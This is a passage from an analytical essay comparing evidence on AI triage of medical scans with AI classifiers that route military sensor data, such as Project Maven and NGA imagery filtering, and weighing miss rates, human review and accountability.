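In the British LungIMPACT trial, reported in March 2026, Woznitza, Smith and colleagues tested whether reading suspicious chest X-rays first would speed up lung cancer diagnosis (*AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway*, 2026). The researchers randomly assigned weekdays to AI triage or routine care, according to a companion study, *Implementing AI innovation in radiology departments in the English NHS*. On triage days, X-rays with signs of possible cancer went for immediate reporting. Unlike MASAI, the trial tested only the effect of priority.

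UCLH BRC's *AI-driven prioritisation of abnormal chest X-rays does not speed up lung cancer* gives the main results of the study. The study included 93,326 X-rays from five English hospital trusts, and 558 of the patients had lung cancer.

| Median time | With AI priority | Without |
|---|---|---|
| X-ray to report | 34 hours | 47 hours |
| X-ray to CT scan | 53 days | 53 days |
| X-ray to fast-tracked CT scan | 6 days | 7 days |
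| X-ray to cancer diagnosis | 44 days | 46 days |

ReachMD's *AI Chest X-Ray Prioritization Did Not Shorten Lung Cancer Pathway* (2026) reports no clear improvement in time to CT when AI prioritized chest X-rays. Time to CT with prioritization was 0.97 times as long as without it (95% confidence interval 0.93 to 1.02), so reordering is unlikely to have shortened the wait by more than about 7%.

Waiting for the X-ray report accounts for only a small part of the time to diagnosis. Even if diagnosis had come sooner by all 13 hours saved on the report, a 46-day wait would have been only about 1% shorter. Patients spent most of the wait after the report, waiting for scans, clinic appointments and specialist meetings. England's recommended pathway includes a CT scan within 72 hours of a suspicious X-ray, but only 477 patients in the trial had one that soon. Woznitza and colleagues conclude that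 hospitals should not use AI to reorder chest X-rays requested by family doctors, although they would study it again as part of a redesigned pathway.

The trial also found that cancer patients waited a median of 38 days for a diagnosis when the software had flagged the X-ray and the radiologist had reported an abnormality. In the 53 cases where the software had flagged the X-ray but the radiologist had reported no abnormality, the median wait was 106 days. Reading an X-ray sooner doesn't help if the radiologist then reports it as normal. When the software hadn't flagged the X-ray and the radiologist had reported no abnormality, the median wait was 177 days.

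The 177 days do not measure the harm done by reordering alone, because these patients had also received a normal report from a person. To isolate that harm, researchers would need to compare cancers that the software scored as normal on triage days with similar cancers on ordinary days. The normal report delayed diagnosis by months, and a lower place in the list would probably have added only hours or days.

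LungIMPACT doesn't rule out a benefit in emergencies. A stroke team that is ready to act can make use of an extra 20 minutes, unlike a clinic with a six-week waiting list. But even in Seyam's emergency department, consultations with other specialists took about as long to happen after the software was introduced (163 minutes) as before (166 minutes). To know whether reordering helps patients, hospitals have to measure the time to treatment as well as the time to a report.

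### What American regulators allow triage software to claim

The FDA authorised the first triage program of this kind in 2018, to speed up the reading of scans from patients with possible strokes. It has since cleared more than 87 such programs. It calls the category "computer-aided triage and notification", which the federal rule 21 CFR 892.2080 defines as software that helps prioritise medical images and notifies clinicians when a time-sensitive one is ready for review.

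Under the rule, the software also may not mark or direct attention to part of the original image, or remove cases from the reading queue. It runs alongside standard care, which remains the default for every case. A company whose product has only this authorisation can't market it as a way to diagnose or locate a bleed, or to decide that a scan needs no human reading. A product that removes cases from human reading needs a different authorisation, such as the one the FDA gave AutoPap for cervical smears.

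These limits affect how we should judge the studies. Avondo defended Aidoc's product partly as a "safety net" that catches bleeds radiologists overlook, but the triage category does not cover detection. The Seoul software showed where suspected bleeds were alongside the original images, so its results come from a product that does more than the American definition of triage allows.

The rule prevents software from taking a scan out of the queue but not from moving it further back. Unflagged patients still receive standard care by default, but they receive it two or twelve minutes later in the examples above. Mastrianni and colleagues argue that an assessment of a triage product's benefits and risks should therefore include patients with conditions the product was not designed to find.

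## Public evidence on classifiers that route military sensor data

The FDA has a public rule on what triage software may do with the scans it doesn't flag. For the best-known military classifiers, outsiders have to infer this from speeches, congressional testimony, news reports and one journalist's book. These sources give far more detail about how fast the software works and how many people use it than about the imagery it doesn't flag.

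### Project Maven and the Maven Smart System

Robert Work, then US deputy secretary of defense, approved Project Maven in April 2017 so that software could help analyse drone video. He had seen a demonstration in which a start-up's model put a white dot on the screen whenever a particular object appeared. These details come from Katrina Manson's 2026 book *Project Maven*, which Kraus (2026) reviews in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*. Manson, a Bloomberg reporter, conducted hundreds of interviews, and much of what the public knows about the programme's failures comes from her reporting.

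"Maven" now refers to two connected systems. NGA Maven is the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency's set of computer-vision models, which detect objects in satellite images and drone video. The software company Palantir supplies the Maven Smart System, a map display that combines those detections with other data. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from a Washington think tank, describes how a user can select a detected object, compare the weapons within reach, order a strike and watch the result in one program.

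In March 2026, Deputy Secretary of Defense Steve Feinberg told officials to make the Maven Smart System a program of record, with stable long-term funding, by the end of September. DefenseScoop's *DOD components face ‘aggressive’ timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026) reports that his memo also moved the system's administration from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026) reports that every regional command already used the system. CSIS reports that American forces used it to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war with Iran.

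The documented allied uses involve the same software. Kraus writes that NATO bought its own version of the Smart System in the spring of 2025. In 2022, soldiers of the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps began using Maven to find possible Russian targets, and passed the locations to Ukraine. They sent 70 locations on some days and 267 on the busiest. These counts measure the system's output, but not how many targets it missed.

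### What happens to data without a flag

Maven began by marking objects on video that people were already watching. Its first users, special operators in Somalia, soon disconnected it. In an interview with Hendrix (2026), *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, Manson explains that the software judged each frame separately, so its marks flickered on and off, and that it marked far too many things. The team then sent someone who understood drone analysis to help the operators adjust it. During a live raid, the software detected a person hiding in bushes whom none of the human screeners had seen.

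In this arrangement, analysts could still notice anything the software failed to mark, unless the marks had made them less attentive. But the programme's founders also wanted to free people from watching screens. Cameron Stanley, a former Maven leader who now runs the Chief Digital and AI Office, said in a public demonstration that people at screens get tired and distracted and "miss things". DefenseScoop quotes him as saying that the aim was to "tip and cue the right systems" so that nobody had to stare at a screen for 16 hours a day.

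*The Brain of the Battlefield*, an Army account on DVIDS of a 2026 exercise, describes the Smart System as a "digital spotter" that flags vehicles and equipment in thousands of hours of video, "bypassing hours of tedious monitoring and scanning". If nobody monitors the video or later checks the unflagged parts, those parts have been removed from human reading.

Satellite imagery is handled in a similar way. At a conference in June 2026, Rear Admiral Michael Baker, NGA's associate director for operations, said that the first thing an analyst does with an image is run computer vision on it. MeriTalk's *NGA Official Details AI Blueprint to Operationalize AI Across Agency* quotes him as saying that the computer is "already helping me to know which images to look at". This is the clearest official statement that software directs human attention at NGA. He could be describing software that reorders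 the queue or software that removes images from it. The effect may be the same, because analysts have more images than they can review and may never reach those low in the queue.

The table summarises the likely design in each case.

| Use | What people do with unflagged data | Likely routing design |
|---|---|---|
| Drone video in Somalia, from 2017 | Watch it | Marks on data that people still view |
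| Drone video in the 2026 Army exercise | Apparently skip most of it | Removal from reading |
| Satellite images at NGA, 2026 | Unclear | Reordering or removal from reading |

Officials often emphasise that people check the software's results, and CSIS writes that analysts remain responsible for reviewing and validating AI-generated labels. Reviewing labels can catch false alarms, but not vehicles that the software failed to label. A user watching live video might still notice an unlabelled truck beside a labelled one, but a map of detections wouldn't show the unlabelled truck at all.

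Even the check on flagged items may be brief. Kraus quotes an officer who described agreeing with the software in quick succession: "Accept. Accept. Accept." Manson told GZERO Media (2026) that the system could process about 1,000 targets a day before it included large language models and 5,000 afterwards, and that the ability to cross-check the targets was eroding.

### More imagery than people can view

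NGA's deputy director, Markham (2026), told Congress in *National Security Space Programs* that the agency had over 15,000 "GEOINT professionals" at more than 200 sites. Not all of them can be imagery analysts, since NGA also makes maps and navigation charts. NGA's former director, Whitworth (2025), said in *VADM Whitworth Delivers Keynote at 2025 GEOINT Symposium* that the agency stored more than 290 petabytes of data in the cloud.

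Neither figure shows how much imagery a person could view. CSIS cites a better guide: in 2022, the chief technology officer of Maxar, a commercial satellite operator, said that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of its imagery. Keeping up with Maxar's imagery alone would therefore take about 31,000 analysts, twice NGA's stated workforce.

Collection has grown since then. Edwards (2026) reports in *Chris Scolese on AI's Role in NRO's Space-Based Intel Capability Delivery* that the National Reconnaissance Office, which operates America's spy satellites, added more than 200 satellites in two years. The satellites vary in size and purpose, so their number can't be converted into hours of analysis.

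The detections are also too numerous for people to check. Whitworth said that NGA gets "millions" a day and uses AI to help sift them. Even one million would come to 67 a day for every GEOINT professional at the agency, including those who don't analyse images. NGA therefore appears to use at least two filters, one that detects objects in the imagery and another that helps decide which detections deserve attention. Either filter could miss an important vehicle, so the accuracy of the first model alone wouldn't be enough to calculate how many the whole workflow misses.

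Nobody has published a reliable figure for how much footage people viewed before Maven. CSIS says that precise data are not public. It also says that the military had more cameras than trained analysts in Iraq and Afghanistan, and that some drones filmed around the clock without anyone reviewing the footage. This seems to conflict with RAND's 2012 description of Air Force crews watching all their video as it came in, but RAND may have been describing only the feeds that had a crew.

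Before automation, analysts also concentrated on places they already knew. Susan Kalweit, then NGA's director of analysis, said they might spend up to half their time on familiar activity in locations "where everybody is already looking" (Lopez, *Artificial Intelligence Can Free Imagery Analysts to Focus More on the Unknown*). A filter that handled this work could give analysts time to search elsewhere and perhaps find targets they previously had no chance of seeing.

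Defense Daily's *Maven Speeding Ability To Comb Through Imagery, NGA's Whitworth Says* reports Whitworth's statement that computer vision let analysts sort through 40% more sensor imagery in a year. This is useful evidence of higher output, but if collection also grew by 40%, analysts would still have sorted the same share of it. The figure also doesn't separate images that an analyst examined from those that software cleared.

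### How accurate is Maven?

The first published accuracy figure dates from December 2017, when the Maven team tried its software on video from ScanEagle drones in the Middle East. Trajectory's *Operationalizing Project Maven*, citing the news site Defense One, reports that after a week the software could identify people, vehicles and types of building with about 80% accuracy. But Kraus, summarising Manson's account of the early work in Somalia, writes that more than half of the detections were wrong.

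Both figures could be true of the same software. Suppose a video shows 100 vehicles, and the software marks 80 of them along with 100 rocks and shadows. It has found 80% of the vehicles, but 56% of its marks are wrong. The first percentage is needed to work out what a filter would miss, while the second matters to the people who check the marks.

Bloomberg published the best-known comparison of Maven with human analysts in February 2024. Members of the 18th Airborne Corps correctly identified a tank 84% of the time, while Maven did so about 60% of the time, a rate that could fall to 30% on a snowy day. OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024) recounts the feature's opening scene, set at an Army base in North Carolina in 2020. Software scanned satellite images and suggested a decommissioned tank as a target, soldiers confirmed the choice, and the system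 sent a message to a rocket launcher.

Those percentages don't make clear what the test measured. "Identify a tank" might mean finding the tank in a large image, or telling it apart from a truck once someone has pointed to it. The comparison also omits the number of tanks, the quality of the images, the software's threshold and the analysts' own score in snow. It shows that Maven was worse than people at some recognition task, but a filter in actual use could have hidden more or less than 40% of the tanks from analysts.

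We can still use the numbers to illustrate why the human baseline matters, if we assume that they are sensitivities and that the software's errors are unrelated to the analysts'. Analysts who looked at every image would find 84 of 100 tanks. If they opened only the images that Maven had flagged, they would see 60 of the tanks and recognise about 50, which is 34 fewer than without the filter. If snow affected only the software, they would find about 25, which is 59 fewer.

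But if analysts had time for only half of the images and chose them at random, they would find 42 tanks without Maven, compared with 50 with it. On these assumptions, the filter helps whenever analysts would otherwise view less than 60% of the images, or less than 30% in snow. In practice, analysts would look first where they expected tanks, so they would find more than they would by choosing at random, and the break-even point would be lower.

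*Point, click, destroy*, a review of Manson's book, says that Maven's algorithms struggled with snow in Ukraine and with Russian tanks that had lost their turrets. Training one algorithm might take 10,000 accurately labelled images. In 2021 and 2022, the military narrowed more than 1,500 algorithms to about two dozen for use in Ukraine.

Manson told Hendrix about a similar weakness at sea. The Pentagon wanted to put Maven algorithms on small drone boats to identify Chinese ships, but spray on the lens sometimes stopped the software from tracking a vessel. Bad weather affects many images at once, so a yearly average could look acceptable even if the software missed most targets on bad-weather days.

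These results are dated, because NGA and its contractors have had more than two years to improve the models since the Bloomberg article. CSIS says that the Smart System's performance has "improved dramatically" since an assessment of exercises held in 2023 and 2024. NGA says that Maven's achievements include improving its models' accuracy "to meet or exceed human" detection. That may be true for some objects and conditions, but NGA doesn't specify which, and it is judging its own product, so its claim doesn't show whether the gap in snow has closed.

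### Newer figures mostly measure speed

Officials have published several newer figures, most of them about speed. Whitworth said in May 2025 that the delay in running NGA's models had improved by 80% in about a year and a half, or "in the year since" Maven became a program of record. Markham reported in March 2026 that, according to the regional commands, Maven had cut the time to detect an object of interest "by as much as 80 percent in some cases". Whitworth's figure covers the time the computers take, while Markham's covers the whole search for an object. Markham's figure is also the best result, so the typical saving may be much smaller.

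Markham also testified that tools for detecting changes, extracting features and recognising patterns now do about 30% of "basic analytic work". The tools may do part of the work on every image, so this figure does not necessarily mean that 30% of the images go unviewed.

According to an assessment quoted by CSIS, a team of about 20 using the Smart System in the 18th Airborne Corps' Scarlet Dragon exercises matched the performance of an American targeting cell from the Iraq war that had more than 2,000 people. Whitworth says the team exceeded the cell's performance. The comparison is between an exercise and a real war two decades earlier, and "performance" here means efficiency, so a team could select targets as quickly as the earlier cell while missing more of them.

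Whitworth added that Army leaders want units to make 1,000 "high-quality decisions" an hour about which targets to choose or dismiss. If a team of 20 divided these decisions equally, each person would have 72 seconds per decision. That is longer than a Norwegian radiologist usually spends on a mammogram, but a targeting decision can lead to an attack on someone.

Contractors' claims need the most caution because contractors have products to sell. Everforth ECS (2026), which works on NGA Maven, says its work helped the programme "exemplify the power of AI in national security". Palantir says the number of Smart System users has doubled every six months for more than two years. CSIS applies this rate to a reported 20,000 users in May 2025 and infers about 80,000 in 2026. Official counts for NGA Maven rose much more slowly, from 20,000 in Whitworth's speech the same month to over 30,000 in Markham's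 testimony ten months later. The methods for counting users may differ between the two systems, but a large number of users wouldn't show that either system is accurate.

The table sets out the main performance figures by origin.

| Period | Published result | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | About 80% accuracy on drone video | Trade magazine, citing a news site |
| From 2017 | More than half of detections wrong in early use | Journalism, from Manson's interviews |
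| Published 2024 | Tanks identified 84% of the time by people, about 60% by Maven and as little as 30% in snow | Bloomberg |
| 2023–2024 | About 20 people matched a cell of more than 2,000 | Assessment of exercises, repeated by NGA |
| 2025 | 80% improvement in the models' delay | NGA |
| 2026 | Up to 80% less time to detect an object | NGA, relaying reports from users |
| 2026 | About 5,000 targets processed a day, up from 1,000 | Journalism, from Manson |

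Only the first and third might describe the share of real objects that the software found, but neither includes enough detail to be sure. None of the seven measures how many targets analysts would have found in data the software did not flag.

### Intelligence that no person has checked

NGA uses software to choose what analysts see, and it goes further by sending out products labelled "machine-generated GEOINT". Breaking Defense's *‘No human hands’* quotes Whitworth as saying the label means a product "has not been touched by human hands". He wanted commanders and the president to know this so that they could ask further questions.

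The label contains a matrix showing whether a machine distributed the product, analysed the image or did both. If a machine only sent out an analyst's report, the report has still had human review, but if it also analysed the image, the first person to check the finding may be the commander who receives it. NGA declined to release a picture of the label or its full text. A spokesperson said software fills in the label automatically.

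In the triage designs for breast screening, people still read the exams that score high, but here the software's positive findings can bypass the analyst as well. Whitworth did set a limit, saying that for targeting, warnings of attack and safe navigation, a model may need to be "humble enough to accept that a human needs to double check", though "may" leaves open whether that check is compulsory.

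A commander who reads the label knows to be cautious about the product. But if the software overlooks a missile launcher, there is no product to label, so no one gets that warning.

In May 2026, NGA's new director, Lieutenant General Michele Bredenkamp, said that the agency was finishing a framework for becoming an "AI first organization", according to Breaking Defense's *AI blueprint coming soon to NGA to help operationalize GEOINT* (2026). NGA's head of commercial operations said that 85 to 90% of the work under Luno, a set of contracts through which companies sell the agency unclassified analysis, already uses computer vision, machine learning or another form of AI, according to Defense Daily's *Vast Majority Of Luno Contracts Use Artificial Intelligence, NGA’s Commercial Chief Says*. AI may therefore have filtered imagery before the agency receives it.

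### Rules, tests and audits

American leaders often say there will always be "a human in the loop", but Manson pointed out to Hendrix that Defense Department policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which could mean no more than supervision. In her reporting from 2023 and 2024, the Smart System's developers counted six points in their decision cycle that involved a person. Software was replacing people at three of them, and at one the person was becoming a supervisor. A commander still made the final decision to strike.

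A policy that requires human judgement in the use of force doesn't settle how a filter should treat unflagged data. A commander can satisfy the policy by carefully examining every proposed target, even if the software has missed half of the enemy's vehicles, because those vehicles are never put forward for review.

NGA has a separate process for approving models. It launched a pilot called Accreditation of GEOINT AI Models in August 2024 and had accredited two models by May 2025, one of which NGA Maven uses. Whitworth said the agency had set criteria for a "model card", a standard description of a model, and that accreditation should assure users of the model's "integrity and precision". Precision often means the share of detections that are correct, which doesn't account for missed objects, though he may have meant the word in its everyday sense. The process could include a limit on missed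 objects, but the announcement doesn't mention one.

Military exercises would be a good place to count a classifier's misses. The organisers know where they put the tanks, so they could compare a list of every vehicle with the ones the software flagged, and repeat the test in snow or with camouflage. The published accounts of the Scarlet Dragon exercises concentrate on staffing and speed instead. CSET's *Building the Tech Coalition*, a Georgetown University study of how soldiers and companies developed the Smart System in those exercises, says that details of the system itself are not appropriate to publish. NGA analysts also tested AI tools in early 2026 during KEEN EDGE, an exercise with Japan and Australia, but Markham's testimony about the test gives no results.

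Making the Smart System a program of record might produce better evidence. Feinberg's memo says that the change will "ensure use of rigorous testing and evaluation standards". Those standards would need to cover data the system doesn't flag. They could leave that data out and still test whether the system is reliable, secure and easy to use. Emelia Probasco, a researcher at Georgetown, told DefenseScoop that the timetable felt aggressive for a program that had grown so quickly.

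Independent auditors have examined Maven, but their report is classified. In September 2024, the Pentagon's inspector general announced a joint evaluation with the inspector general of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) of how effectively NGA had integrated Maven (DoD OIG, *Project Announcement*, 2024). The report came out on 11 February 2026, and DoD OIG states that no redacted version is available. The public entry for Department of War OIG's *Joint Evaluation of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency’s Integration of Maven* (2026) lists one recommendation, which is still open and whose text is also classified.

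The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, has criticised the wider effort to connect American sensors, commanders and weapons. Its April 2025 report, as summarised by CSIS, found that the Pentagon had no framework for guiding that effort and had yet to set concrete goals and track progress towards them. It also found "limited awareness" of the lessons from experiments. That is a reason to doubt that units would reliably learn about a blind spot another unit had discovered, but it isn't a test of Maven's detection.

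Reporters are unlikely to fill the gap through official channels. Maven has been exempt from their freedom-of-information requests for years, Kraus writes, and its budget is classified. When DefenseScoop asked about the system in 2026, the Pentagon declined to comment, citing operational security, and Palantir referred questions back to the Pentagon. Officials told Manson that they could control the software's errors rather well, but she told NPR (2026) that this claim needs continual testing.

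The public record leaves out the facts needed to judge the filter: the threshold for a flag, the miss rate for each type of object and kind of weather, and whether anyone regularly checks a sample of unflagged imagery. NGA may have measured all of these in secret. It has good reasons not to publish some of the results, since an enemy who knew that detection halved in snow could wait for snow to move its tanks. NGA could confirm that it samples unflagged imagery without giving an enemy that kind of advantage, but it hasn't done so publicly.

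## Whether the medical evidence transfers to military sensor data

Pierson (2026), a former director for analysis at NGA, argues in *Sensing the Threat* that imagery analysts should follow medicine's example. She calls radiology "the instructive parallel" because, where AI is used most effectively, it makes the first pass and doctors remain responsible for the diagnosis. She wants agencies to make machine detection the default and have analysts scan images by hand only when they can justify it.

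This goes further than most of the medical evidence. Of MASAI, PRAIM, AITIC and the Danish programme, only AITIC tested a workflow that left low-scoring exams unread, and even there two radiologists still read those same exams as part of the standard workflow. Pierson's source for the medical parallel is a newspaper article.

The trials might still support her proposal if military surveillance resembled screening in the ways that matter, but screening researchers could rely on several conditions that are weak or missing in military work.

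### Misses that come to light

Armies have no equivalent of the cancer registry that shows which cancers a screening programme missed. An army may learn that it missed a missile launcher when the launcher fires, but it usually won't find out that it missed a supply truck. Even when it learns of a miss, it needs the old imagery to tell whether the filter discarded the target or the sensor never recorded it.

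Even mistaken strikes can stay hidden for years. In 2019, American special forces raided the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria. Shabibi (2026) writes in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* that Maven detected a nearby vehicle that human observers had missed, and that the ground commander then called in an attack. The attack killed two men and maimed a third, who said they were farm labourers on their way home. The military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review. Maven's role became public only in 2026, through Manson's book. The number of strikes that Maven has aided is still classified (Shabibi, 2026, *Maven's dawn*), so outsiders can't work out how often a flag leads to a mistake.

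Retraining can also make misses permanent when there is no independent record of them. If engineers take new examples only from images the old model flagged, the new model never learns from the targets the old one missed.

### Targets that change and hide

Military targets change more than breast cancers, which look much as they did ten years ago. Armies modify their equipment, so a model trained on a fixed set of images soon goes out of date, and secrecy rules often keep developers from the images they need to retrain it. A pathologist can usually settle whether a lump is cancer, but identifying a military target can require finer distinctions. Pierson notes that knowing an object is a tank is often enough for general analysis, but that for targeting, the difference between two Russian models, the T-72 and the T-90, can have legal and operational consequences.

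A test result therefore goes out of date quickly. AITIC took 22 months, and its results appeared about two years after it ended. A military model might go through many versions in that time. Pierson wants agencies to retrain their models continually, which would help the models recognise new equipment but also change which images nobody sees. If machine detection is the default, each new version needs its own check for misses.

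Military sensor data also differs from medical images because an adversary can study the software and disguise targets to evade it. Ihor Matviyuk, who runs a Ukrainian drone company, says in Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026) that automatic targeting captures less than half of targets because of camouflage. This is one practitioner's estimate, and since camouflage fools people too, it doesn't show how many of the missed targets an analyst would have found.

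In at least one exercise, a person recognised someone in disguise whom the software had missed. *The Triage Trap* (Talbert, 2026) describes software that monitored a hotel's surveillance cameras. A role-player lowered their head, wore a simple disguise and left by a side exit, and the software gave that camera's video a low priority. When another sensor suggested that the person had gone, an analyst rewound the footage and recognised them by their uneven walk. Talbert, a US Army Reserve officer and data scientist, was on the team using the software. The team discovered the miss only because it had kept the footage and had a second source of information, much as a screening programme has an archive and a registry.

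An enemy who adapts can also make an average miss rate unreliable. Suppose a filter misses 3% of vehicles in the open and 50% of vehicles under netting. If one vehicle in ten is under netting, the filter misses 7.7% overall. If the enemy notices that netting works and covers eight in ten, the filter misses about 41%, even though the software hasn't changed.

Decoys cause the opposite problem by filling the queue with false alarms, which keeps analysts from reaching the real ones. Talbert cites open-source accounts of Chinese exercises in which decoy artillery and misleading movements drew strikes from one side, which lost about half its forces.

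### Prevalence and local thresholds

The people who run a screening programme know roughly how many cancers to expect. Suppose a filter catches 90% of true cases and wrongly flags 1% of everything else. If 80 of 10,000 exams show cancer, 42% of its flags would be right. If one of 10,000 video clips shows a target, a filter with the same error rates would be right in fewer than 1% of its flags.

Military analysts often don't know how common targets are in their footage, and this can change within a day. If an armoured brigade moves into an area and targets become 100 times as common, the same filter discards 100 times as many of them. Without knowing the prevalence, an analyst can't say how likely a flag is to be right, and a commander can't say how many targets the discarded footage probably contains.

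Setting the threshold also requires local data. The same software gave its top score to noticeably fewer of the detected cancers in Bergen than in Stavanger. Dr Paola Clauser, whose department in Vienna uses such software in practice, says each institution should regularly test its system on a separate set of exams that represents its own patients (Diagnostic Imaging, 2026). She warns that even experienced radiologists might not notice that an update to the software or the mammography machine had changed the software's performance.

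A military may have suitable data for a long-running campaign. Shabibi writes that Maven's first models for Somalia were trained on thousands of hours of drone footage from that country, where American forces had operated for over a decade. A military entering a new war may have no comparable archive, and a threshold that discards 3% of vehicles in a desert could discard far more in a forest without anyone knowing.

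Models can also learn the wrong clue. *Bad, mad, and cooked* (2022), an article on responsibility for civilian deaths, describes a model that learned to predict serious covid from whether patients were lying down when scanned, because the sickest patients usually were. The article suggests applying to military decisions what medicine has learned about where AI helps and where it does harm. A vehicle detector could similarly learn to recognise the roads and hangars around tanks in its training images, and then miss a tank in an orchard. Local testing can expose such a shortcut before people rely on the model.

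### Regulators and second checks

When AutoPap's maker wanted the machine to clear cervical smears without human review, the FDA's advisers asked for prospective studies first. The military has no comparable public process for deciding whether a filter may keep imagery from analysts. Rosen and Anderson-Samways write in *AI Decision Support Systems* that the Pentagon's main policy on autonomy in weapons, Directive 3000.09, does not cover software that analyses intelligence or recommends targets.

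Such oversight is possible despite secrecy, because inspectors with clearance can see failures that the public can't. The inspectors general who evaluated Maven did so for one report. A medical regulator can also collect reports of failures from many hospitals over years and restrict a product that repeatedly fails. Without a military counterpart, a unit that discovers a blind spot in a filter may have no dependable way to get it withdrawn from other units.

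Screening programmes can also safely check a positive result with imaging and biopsy before any treatment. They can therefore tolerate many false alarms and set a low threshold to catch more cancers.

Some military detections only prompt another pass by a drone, which serves the same purpose as a biopsy. But if a detection can lead to a strike and the checks in between are weak, a low threshold puts the wrong people at risk, while a high one discards more real targets.

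A strike on a school in Minab, Iran, on 28 February 2026 shows how the checks can fail. It killed at least 168 people, according to UN and Iranian officials cited by Military Times. The school stood on land that was once part of a naval compound, and the American target database still listed the site as military. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, relaying a Los Angeles Times report, says that an analyst had noted changes at the site in 2019, but in a tool with no link to the target database. Target vetting, the military's process for checking the intelligence behind a target, is optional, and it is unclear whether anyone used it here.

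Available reports don't establish that AI chose the school. Former officials quoted by Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, blame the people who compiled the target list. Albergotti adds that software could have helped, since a closer comparison of satellite images, or an internet search, might have prevented the strike. The Minab strike is therefore evidence that a second check was missing, and it even supports more machine review, provided the software looks for signs of civilian life.

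### A filter that finds vehicles and loses the school

A mammography classifier has to find one disease. Military reviewers use imagery to look for both targets and anyone nearby whom they must not harm. A model that finds every vehicle and weapon could still discard images that show civilians.

The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* reports that satellite images of the site had shown walls, separate entrances, a playground and sports markings for years. A filter that scores images for vehicles would have correctly given all of those images a low score. Video raises the same problem. If a filter keeps the ten minutes in which an armed truck stops outside a house but discards the afternoon in which children went inside, the officer who approves a strike does not see the children.

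A trial that counted only missed vehicles would show no loss in either case. In the emergency-room simulation by Mastrianni and colleagues, patients similarly waited longer if no program screened for their type of bleed. Military testers would have to count missed signs of civilians separately from missed vehicles. Analysts could also review all recent imagery of a site before a strike, regardless of its scores.

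The law of war requires armed forces to take all feasible precautions against harming civilians. The International Committee of the Red Cross notes the argument that decision-support software can help them do so by allowing quicker and wider analysis. But the Australian Army Research Centre describes ethicists as divided over a tool that would draw a soldier's attention to weapons, camouflage or military vehicles. Because these are all military objects, such a tool could make a soldier better at finding enemies without making civilians any easier to notice. A model trained to recognise signs of civilian life, such as playgrounds, washing lines and queues for bread, would pick out different images.

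### Footage that has no viewer

These weaknesses matter less for images that nobody would have looked at anyway, which include much military imagery. In breast screening, by contrast, a filter removes human readers. In an article reposted by Strategic Study India (2017), an unnamed Defense Department official says that 99% of all drone video had gone unreviewed. The figure is old and poorly sourced, but it fits the more recent estimate for Maxar's satellite images.

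Even a poor filter can then show analysts targets they would never have seen. Improving on crews who already watch the places commanders consider most important is harder. If those places make up 1% of the footage but contain 40% of the targets, a filter that replaced the crews would have to catch more than 40% of all targets to show analysts more than before.

How good a filter has to be therefore depends on what review would happen without it. A screening filter must discard almost nothing that two radiologists would have found, while a filter for footage that nobody watches only has to find enough to justify the time analysts spend on its flags. The lack of a registry or a local threshold makes the benefit hard to measure, but doesn't make the filter worse than having none.

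This argument holds only while the filter is limited to unwatched footage. The table shows what could happen to 100 targets if 40 of them are in watched footage. It uses Bloomberg's percentages for tanks, so analysts recognise 84% of the targets they see and the filter catches 60%. It also assumes that the analysts' errors are unrelated to the filter's and that analysts have time to open every flagged clip.

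| | Found in watched footage (40 targets) | Found in unwatched footage (60 targets) | Found in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 34 | 0 | 34 |
| Filter on everything | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| Filter on unwatched footage only | 34 | 30 | 64 |

Filtering everything raises the total number of targets found by about half, but analysts lose 14 targets in the places commanders had considered most worth watching. Pierson's proposal to make manual scanning the exception would push agencies towards filtering everything. Filtering only the unwatched footage finds the most targets, but it adds to the analysts' work, which agencies often buy filters to reduce.

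Success could also lead to staff cuts. After the Scarlet Dragon exercises, in which a small team reportedly matched a far larger wartime cell, a budget office might reasonably ask how many analysts the military still needs. Or the military might buy more sensors, since the software can handle the extra data. Either way, people would view a smaller share of the footage, and a filter introduced to supplement human review would come to replace it.

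Unwatched footage still has some value because analysts can go back to it, as they did in Talbert's exercise. Pierson wants satellites to process and filter images in orbit, partly so that they send less data to the ground. If a satellite deletes the images it filters out, analysts can't review them later.

Finally, a filter can make people overconfident. A commander who would otherwise know that nobody has looked at a valley may instead see a map without detections and assume the valley is clear. Talbert counts "The AI already checked that" among the most dangerous phrases in operations centres. Suppose there is an even chance that the valley contains a missile launcher, and that the filter would miss it 40% of the time. If the filter flags nothing, the chance of a launcher is still 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.5), or 29%, even if the filter never raises a false alarm.

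### Do soldiers defer to software?

Radiologists found fewer cancers when software had missed them, so we might expect soldiers to defer to software too. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin tested this on 236 US Army cadets at West Point in *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026). They compared the cadets with 702 people of similar age and education from the international survey in Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023).

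Each person had up to ten seconds to classify an aircraft as friendly or hostile, then received a recommendation from an AI system or a human analyst and could change their answer. In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer in 3.9% of trials and members of the public in 9.0%. Those percentages include rounds where the advice was right. When it was wrong, the adjusted estimates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public. Kahn and colleagues think military and AI training may explain the difference but acknowledge that their study can't prove this.

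They also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, and conclude that people distrusted the software more often than they trusted it too much. The 45% figure is probably too high. They analysed nearly as many trials as there were easy rounds with AI advice, so they seem to have included people who had already answered correctly and had no reason to switch.

The experiment's main limitation as evidence about filters is that it tested only errors of commission, in which people act on wrong advice. Kahn and colleagues say they could not test errors of omission, in which people fail to act because the software raised no alert. A filter causes errors of omission when it misses something. The mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues doesn't measure a filter's effect either, because its readers saw every image.

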